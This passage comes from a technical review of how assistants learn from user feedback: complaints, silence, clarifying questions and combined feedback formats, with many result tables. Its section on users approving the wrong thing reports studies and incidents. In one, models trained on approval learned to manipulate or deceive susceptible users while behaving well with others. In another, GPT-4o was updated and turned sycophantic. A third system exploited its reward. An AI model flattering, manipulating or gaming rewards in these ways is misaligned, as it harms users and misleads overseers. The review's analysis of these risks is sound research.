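The Bayesian assumption also fits complaints badly. Suppose that a bare "YES" and the longer answer are equally likely, and that users write "I said YES or NO only" after 80% of long answers and 5% of bare ones. By Bayes' rule, the complaint raises the probability that the answer was the long one from 50% to 94%. The signal for the long answer would be ln(0.94/0.50) = 0.63, so training would reinforce the behaviour the user complained about.

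The method avoids this because the real model doesn't behave like the idealised one. It is prompted to use the message as guidance, so it favours answers that would satisfy the user over answers that would have provoked the complaint. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why the method works, and the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

### What the model learned from real chats

For their main test, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. These conversations included about 50,000 replies with a follow-up. Kleine Buening's team then repeated the training on a random sample of the same size. Higher scores are better on every test in the table.

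| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B, selected chats | Qwen3-8B, random chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and code (ArenaHard-v2) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
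| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The smaller model got worse at hard mathematics and code, and so did the larger one when it learned from random chats. Two other models, from the Olmo family, improved by at most 1.8 points on any test. Most of these changes are small, and each comes from a single reported run.

The gains didn't come from copying the logged replies, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate those replies, its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9. But because the replies came from other models, the trained model never received a reaction to its own writing.

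Simulated users reacted to the model's replies. One simulated user preferred short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 exchanges, this user preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When the researchers reversed the preference after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new one. However, a single language model both played the user and judged the replies. It was instructed to comment briefly and only on the stated preference, whereas real users rarely give such focused feedback.

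Follow-ups can also show which part of a long task went wrong, which a single score for the whole task can't. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, trained customer-service agents with a reward for completing the task and a smaller one for each stretch of work between two user messages. A stretch scored +1 if the user then confirmed something or supplied requested information, and −1 if the user asked for clarification, objected or changed their mind. Average success on nine sets of tasks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. In a single test run, the gain disappeared when each reaction was credited to the neighbouring stretch instead, so it depended on matching reactions to the right stretch. These users were simulated too, and the simulator supplied the label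 for each reaction.

### Does the content of a complaint help?

Self-distillation uses the full content of the user's follow-up. Liu and colleagues tested whether that content is useful beyond showing that the user was dissatisfied. They took conversations with negative feedback from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of people trying out different chatbots. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new replies to each request, one based on the request alone and the other based on the request, the old reply and the complaint.

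A reward model then compared the two replies. On LMSYS, it preferred the reply written with the complaint 19% of the time when given only the original request. When also given the complaint, it preferred that reply 48% of the time, still no better than chance. The WildChat results were similar.

Liu and colleagues also trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new replies of each kind. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the benchmark, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from real users in WildBench.

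| Source of chats and model | MT-Bench, complaint unseen | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint unseen | WildBench, complaint used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised scores in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons but lowered them in all four on WildBench. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before training. One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely.

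Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and the judges are at fault. They took 500 hard requests with good answers and had a language model create 2,000 faulty answers by planting errors of four kinds, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each faulty answer with and without simulated feedback that explained the error. The researchers ran the same comparison on 1,000 pieces of real feedback.

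Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision solved the problem. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions side by side, without the feedback, and picked the better one. The last column covers only the cases where the revision made with feedback solved the problem and the other did not, so a perfect judge would score 100%.

| Answers and model revising them | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Judge picked the solved version |
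| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Real feedback, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real feedback, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(The paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B on planted errors.) Even telling Qwen3-8B only that something was wrong raised its success on planted errors to 59.5%.

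When two answers differed only in a planted error, the judge preferred the original to the corrupted one at least 96% of the time. It was less accurate when both answers had been revised, which changes style as well as content. It also did worst on errors that a similar model couldn't fix alone. Gemini 3 Flash, judging Qwen3-8B's revisions, was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix unaided and 72.2% on those it could fix only with feedback.

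The results on real feedback are less reliable than those on planted errors. For real feedback, "solved" means that the revision addressed the feedback, which is easier for a model that has read it. A human annotator also agreed only weakly with the automatic check on real conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on planted errors (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

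The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed, without doing any training, that feedback helps a model repair the reply it refers to. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the repaired replies and tested it on other people's requests. A repair that helps one user can still be bad training data. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan, the vegan recipe is right for that person, but training on it teaches the model to give vegan recipes to anyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out such personal feedback, which removed over half of the feedback they had found, whereas Liu and colleagues kept it.

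They do disagree about Liu's reward-model comparison. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute its results to judges that can't recognise the improvement. This is plausible for the 19%, but less so for the 48%, since the reward model was given the complaint in that test.

### Pairing complaints with new replies

DRIFT makes little use of a complaint's content. It treats a reply that a user complained about as the loser of a comparison and has the current model write the winner. It then trains on these pairs with DPO and repeats the process, using the improved model to write new winners. This suits the data, because complaints are more than twice as common as praise. A rival method, SPIN, uses the replies that users liked as winners.

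Two rounds of DRIFT training on about 11,000 complaints raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. In a comparison that gave each method about 4,000 examples, two rounds of SPIN lowered the score to 37.9. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DRIFT raised the model's win rate from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after a correction for length, so much of the gain may come from longer replies.

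DRIFT does not check that the new reply is better than the old one. Assuming that it is better was probably safe in these experiments, because older GPT models had written the rejected replies. The assumption would be riskier with a current assistant's own logs. DRIFT normally shows the model the user's complaint before it writes the preferred reply, but Wang and colleagues found that withholding the complaint made little difference. The method also worked on a synthetic dataset with no real users. Its success is therefore good evidence for this way of building pairs, but weaker evidence that users' complaints contain especially useful information.

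### Estimating what silence means

DRIFT discards the conversations in which nobody complained. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to learn from them too, using actions such as copying a reply. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that users copy a reply only if they like it and are in a situation where they would act on liking it. A user who likes a reply but has no reason to copy it therefore looks the same in the log as one who dislikes it.

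If p is the probability that the user likes the reply and t is the probability that they would act, the chance that they liked a reply they didn't copy is

p · (1 − t) / (1 − p · t)

Suppose that 60% of users like a reply, and that users who dislike it never copy it. Let t be the chance that a user who likes the reply copies it. If the reply is a set of instructions, which people often save, t might be 0.8, and an uncopied reply has a 23% chance of being liked. If it is part of a casual chat, t might be 0.1, and the chance is 57%. Treating uncopied replies as disliked in both cases would teach the reward model that casual chat is bad.

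ImplicitRM trains one network to estimate p and another to estimate t. It uses the formula to count each uncopied reply as partly liked and partly disliked, updates both networks and repeats. The table gives R², the share of the variation in users' true preferences that each reward model predicted.

| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
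| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The researchers simulated the silence by hiding labels in ordinary rating datasets, so no real user copied or ignored anything. They prove that the method is unbiased if its estimates of who liked a reply and who would act are correct, but the copying data alone can't guarantee this. A 6% copy rate could mean that 60% of users liked the reply and 10% of those copied it, or that 10% liked it and 60% of those copied it. Developers could distinguish these cases by asking a small random sample of silent users what they thought. The method also assumes that copying always means approval, although people sometimes copy a reply to check it or complain about it.

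### Sorting feedback before learning from it

A single message can contain several kinds of feedback. The kettle user might write "You left out the soaking time. Could you put the steps in a table? Also, which kettle should I buy?" Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split such messages into parts and sort each part by its relation to the original request:

- A *Fix* is something every good answer to the request needs, such as the soaking time.
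- A *Spec* is a compatible extra that a good answer could do without, such as the table.
- A *Null* gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as the question about which kettle to buy.

Their system, SLIFT, trains two small add-ons to the same language model. The *Generalist* learns only from Fixes, using the self-distillation method with an extra penalty for drifting from the original model. The *Specialist* learns from Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer unchanged or writes advice for one revision. SLIFT ignores Nulls. It tackles the same problem of scope as C3PO, which had to learn where a user's comment about emojis applied, but SLIFT also has to find the comments.

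In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the parts as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls, so most of the feedback shouldn't change the model's default behaviour. A separate model rated 50% of real feedback as relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with 97% of simulated feedback. This gap is a reason to discount results from simulated users, including the rapid adaptation that Kleine Buening and colleagues report.

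With simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score on new tasks from 49.2 to 55.9, while plain self-distillation reached 49.6. With real feedback, the gains were smaller. Ministral3-14B improved by 3.8 points on precise instructions and 2.5 on general requests. On new requests from real users, its win rate over the logged replies rose by only about one point.

Tests with parts of the system removed support the sorting. When Fixes and Specs both went to the Generalist, Ministral3-14B's score on precise instructions fell from 69.7 to 67.6. When the Specialist trained only on cases that called for a revision, and so never saw an example of leaving a good answer alone, the score dropped to 57.6, below the untrained model's 65.9.

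### When users approve of the wrong thing

All these methods assume that users react well to replies that are good for them. Like paid annotators, users sometimes reward agreement over accuracy. Some also want replies that the developer doesn't want the chatbot to give. Liu and colleagues found that many LMSYS requests that led to praise were attempts to get harmful answers, and the users were praising the chatbot for complying.

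A model trained on users' approval may learn to manipulate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who responded well to such treatment. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two of these users on average, and would have a 13% chance of including none. Adding safety training, or using another language model to filter out bad replies, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler. The researchers decided how the susceptible users would react, so the experiment shows what a model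 can learn from such people but not how common they are.

OpenAI ran into a milder form of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

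In a later, more specific account quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. This diagnosis is OpenAI's own and does not come from a controlled experiment, but it fits what the theory of over-optimisation predicts.

OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the automatic evaluations missed the problem and that some human testers felt the model was slightly "off". The company went ahead because trials in which some users got the new version gave positive results. Those trials also measured what users liked in the short term, so a model that has learned to win approval will do well on them whether or not its replies are any better. Developers therefore need a test that doesn't depend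 on immediate approval, such as checking the model's advice or asking users about it weeks later.

In a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, considers it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. Later work gives this view some support. Zhao and colleagues cite RLUF, a 2025 system that learned from users' reactions to a deployed assistant and began to exploit its reward when its developers optimised too hard.

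Complaints may be safer to learn from than praise, but there is little evidence for this. Models trained with DRIFT did no worse than before in tests on harmful requests and toxic language, but these tests don't measure flattery or manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that self-distillation can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, and that the risk grows when a model keeps adapting to one person. They suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the hindsight prompt, but they don't report testing this.

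## Choosing the next question and combining the answers

An agent that learns from ordinary use has to make do with whatever people happen to say. An agent that can ask questions should choose those whose answers will teach it the most. To compare questions, it needs a measure of its own uncertainty. The usual one is *entropy*:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over the hypotheses, and the result is in bits. Certainty has an entropy of 0, and two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1. After the user preferred reply A, the agent's probabilities were 0.389 for brevity, 0.389 for lists and 0.221 for neither, which gives an entropy of 1.54 bits. The agent started at 1.58 bits, so it has learned very little.

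The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) · H(after that answer)

Suppose the agent asks why the user chose A. It expects the user to name each feature half the time. If the user names brevity, the probabilities become 0.686, 0.093 and 0.221, with an entropy of 1.17 bits. If the user names the list, the first two probabilities swap and the entropy is the same. The gain is 1.54 − 1.17 = 0.37 bits. Repeating the original comparison would gain only 0.10 bits, because either answer would leave brevity and lists equally probable.

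### Questions people can answer

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) rewrite the gain as how unsure the agent is about the user's answer, minus how unsure it would still be if it already knew what the user wanted.

| Question | Agent's uncertainty | User's own uncertainty | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B again? | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Why A? | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
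| Short without a list, or long with one? | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Reply A, or an identical copy of it? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A question that compares two identical options is useless, even though the agent can't predict the answer. An earlier method called volume removal gives identical pairs the highest possible score. In practice, it tends to choose nearly identical pairs, such as a robot moving at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

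Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method. People found the questions chosen by information gain easier in every setting. In the simulations, they also compared the resulting behaviour and preferred what the robot had learned from the information-gain questions.

The calculation only covers hypotheses the agent already has. If this user mostly cares about politeness and none of those hypotheses include it, the formula doesn't count the value of an open question that might reveal it. Even within a fixed set of hypotheses, an open question can convey more information than a comparison, which Hirota and colleagues note can never convey more than 1 bit. To estimate the information gained from a comment, their robot samples possible reward weights and the comments that might go with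 them.

### Breaking the tie

Asking why has the same gain as showing the new pair because the model gives the answers to both questions the same probabilities. For example, a user who cares about brevity is equally likely to name it when asked why and to pick the short reply without a list when shown the pair.

Real reasons may be less reliable than that. If 30% of them are random picks between the two features, asking for a reason gains only 0.17 bits. If half are random, it gains 0.08 bits, less than repeating the old comparison would.

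Some questions also take more effort to answer than others. Bıyık and colleagues subtract the effort a question requires from its information gain, and stop when no question's gain exceeds its effort. This requires a conversion rate between bits and effort, which *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes as a scale factor. If a minute of the user's time counts as 0.2 bits, repeating the comparison is worthwhile only if the user can answer within 30 seconds.

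Bıyık and colleagues prove that this stopping rule is optimal, but they treat the remaining questions as a fixed list. If the agent can adapt to each answer, a question that gains slightly too little to justify asking it on its own may still be worth asking because its answer shows what to ask next.

The same calculation can choose between feedback formats. In experiments in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that if a robot chooses its comparisons by information gain, starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as any other order. This is probably because the robot can then tailor its comparisons to what the demonstrations left unclear.

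A comparison can be a better next question than a demonstration. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative when people are very noisy, even if they are equally noisy in both formats. A noisy demonstrator can produce any of a huge number of uninformative trajectories, while a comparison limits the person to two options that the robot has picked to be informative. Open comments may have the same weakness as demonstrations.

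### How long answers take

Whether asking for a reason takes less effort than asking for another comparison depends mostly on how long the replies take to read and how detailed the reason has to be.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators judged pairs of long replies about documents. A plain comparison took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, it took 455 seconds, or 9% more. They presumably spent most of the time reading. If the kettle replies were that long, asking why would gain 0.37 bits for about 36 extra seconds, while a new pair would take another seven minutes. Asking why would be the better choice even if 30% of the reasons were random.

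A fuller explanation takes more effort. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared replies, then talked through their reasoning while watching a replay of what they had done. If the talking takes longer than judging another pair, the new pair is the better choice for the kettle question, since the gain is the same. But the spoken explanations also helped language models predict how a particular annotator would judge new pairs. Examples with that person's reasoning helped most, and the best set-up was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a model with no examples. Logs of how annotators moved through the page took less effort to collect but often made the predictions worse.

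The extra detail in CH-Wang's data also helped in training an assistant. A language model rewrote the passages that annotators disliked, and the researchers trained the assistant to prefer each rewrite to the version before it. Human judges gave this assistant an Elo score of 1634, compared with 1465 for one trained on the plain comparisons. The size of the gap is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points.

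Judging each aspect separately can take longer than comparing whole documents and still give worse results. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess AI-written legal work at three quality levels, produced by varying the prompt. Comparing two documents took less than half as long as scoring one against a detailed checklist. The rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while those from checklists had 0.15. The gap was much smaller on a measure based on single judgements, with 0.67 for comparisons and 0.54 for checklists. The lawyers may also have recognised differences in style that the prompts produced but the checklists didn't cover.

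Comparisons aren't always faster than scores, though. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to rate each image caption and weren't significantly faster at making comparisons, probably because a comparison involves twice as much reading. A simple good-or-bad rating takes less effort, but *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a robot then needs more ratings.

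Another option is to show more than two behaviours at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave ten experts 21 minutes with a pairwise tool and 21 minutes with one for comparing groups of behaviours. The group tool produced the better policy for seven of the ten. That could easily be chance, and it could also reflect practice, because everyone used the group tool second.

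### Multiplying the evidence

Once the agent has answers in several formats, it can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods:

P(all answers | r) = P(c₁ | r) · P(c₂ | r) · …

Each factor is a noisy-choice formula with its own choice set, grounding function and β. For the first comparison and the reason "because it's shorter", multiplying the factors gives the same probabilities as updating on one answer and then the other.

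The noise estimates matter most when answers conflict. Suppose the user names brevity as the reason for one choice, but then picks a long reply with a list over a short one without. If the agent trusts both answers equally, brevity and lists each end up with a probability of 0.30, and "neither" rises to 0.40. If the agent knows that 30% of reasons are random, lists get 0.47 and brevity 0.21.

A wrong noise estimate can also lead the agent to ask the wrong question. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were very reliable at comparisons and very unreliable at demonstrations. A robot that assumed the same reliability (β = 1) for every format did much worse because it asked for the wrong one. When the simulated people were instead less reliable than the robot assumed in every format, misreading their answers hurt more than choosing the wrong format. In a study with seven users, fitting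 β helped especially when the robot chose the format.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the answers' likelihoods is valid only if the answers are independent given the reward function. A comparison and its reason often aren't independent, because the user gives the reason to explain the choice.

Suppose two replies differ only in length, and the user picks the short one "because it's shorter". The reason adds nothing, since there was no other difference to name. Under the usual model with β = 1, the choice alone makes it 7.4 times as likely that the user likes short replies (a weight of 2) as that they dislike them (a weight of −2). An agent that treats the reason as a second, independent piece of evidence squares this ratio, giving 55. If the user clicked the wrong reply by accident and then defended the choice, as people often did in the choice-blindness experiments, the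 agent becomes very confident in the wrong preference.

The correct product is

P(choice, reason | r) = P(choice | r) · P(reason | choice, r)

The second factor is the chance that someone who has made this choice would give this reason. In the example, this chance is the same for both kinds of user, so the odds stay at 7.4. Basu's formula for feature questions also gives 7.4, but only in the version with absolute values. The simpler version gives 55.

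Generated training pairs can also make the model overconfident. Peng's method can turn one answer into 15 extra comparisons, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss treats each one as a separate judgement. Developers can give these pairs less weight, then test the model on new choices by the same people to see whether it is still overconfident.

### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six types of feedback in ten simulated environments: six walking or swimming robots, a robot arm and three driving tasks. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward or from expert policies.

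| Format | What the program provided |
| --- | --- |
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip |
| Comparison | The better of two clips |
| Demonstration | A clip of an expert policy |
| Correction | An expert's improvement on a given clip |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar moments |
| Descriptive comparison | The better of two such groups |

For each format, the researchers fitted reward models to about 10,000 items and trained policies on those models. In three environments, policies trained using some formats matched the expert policies. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best on the swimming robot. Descriptions were also the most robust to added noise, which affected ratings and comparisons more.

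Each of these "descriptions" gives the reward model a nearly exact reward for a particular kind of moment and contains no language. Together, 10,000 of them come close to a table of the true reward function. A person who says "I like short replies" is less precise. The result is a reason to collect feedback about features, but it doesn't show that spoken descriptions beat comparisons.

Metz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of all six reward models, which is simpler than multiplying likelihoods. On one walking robot, the average matched the best single format. On another, it did no better than a typical single format, even when the researchers gave more weight to more certain predictions. In preliminary tests on one robot, corrections were the weakest format, and every pair of formats without them did better than either format alone. Adding another kind of feedback can therefore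 make the result worse.

The study gave every format the same number of items, although a person would take far longer to give 10,000 demonstrations than 10,000 ratings. It also simulated mistakes by adding random noise, which Metz and colleagues acknowledge may underestimate errors such as misclicks. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), however, policies trained on ratings from eight people and policies trained on simulated ratings performed about equally well, even though the people, unlike the simulated raters, often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards.

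### Comparing the formats

The costs below are rough, because they depend so much on how long the behaviour takes to read or watch.

| Format | Identifies best | Cost to the person | Main fault | First check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Which behaviour is better overall | Seconds for short clips, minutes for long replies | Can't separate features that occur together | Compare a pair that separates them |
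| Reason | Which feature decided the choice | From one click to a long spoken explanation | May be invented or incomplete | See whether it predicts the person's later choices |
| Critique | Specific strengths and faults | Careful reading and writing | A model can learn to write it without using it | Fix the fault it names and see whether the verdict changes |
| Free-form comment | Features that nobody listed | One sentence, after seeing one behaviour | The interpreter fills gaps with its own assumptions | Run the interpreter without the comment |
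| Reaction during ordinary use | What a particular reply lacked | None | Rewards whatever pleases people at the time | Ask the same users again weeks later |
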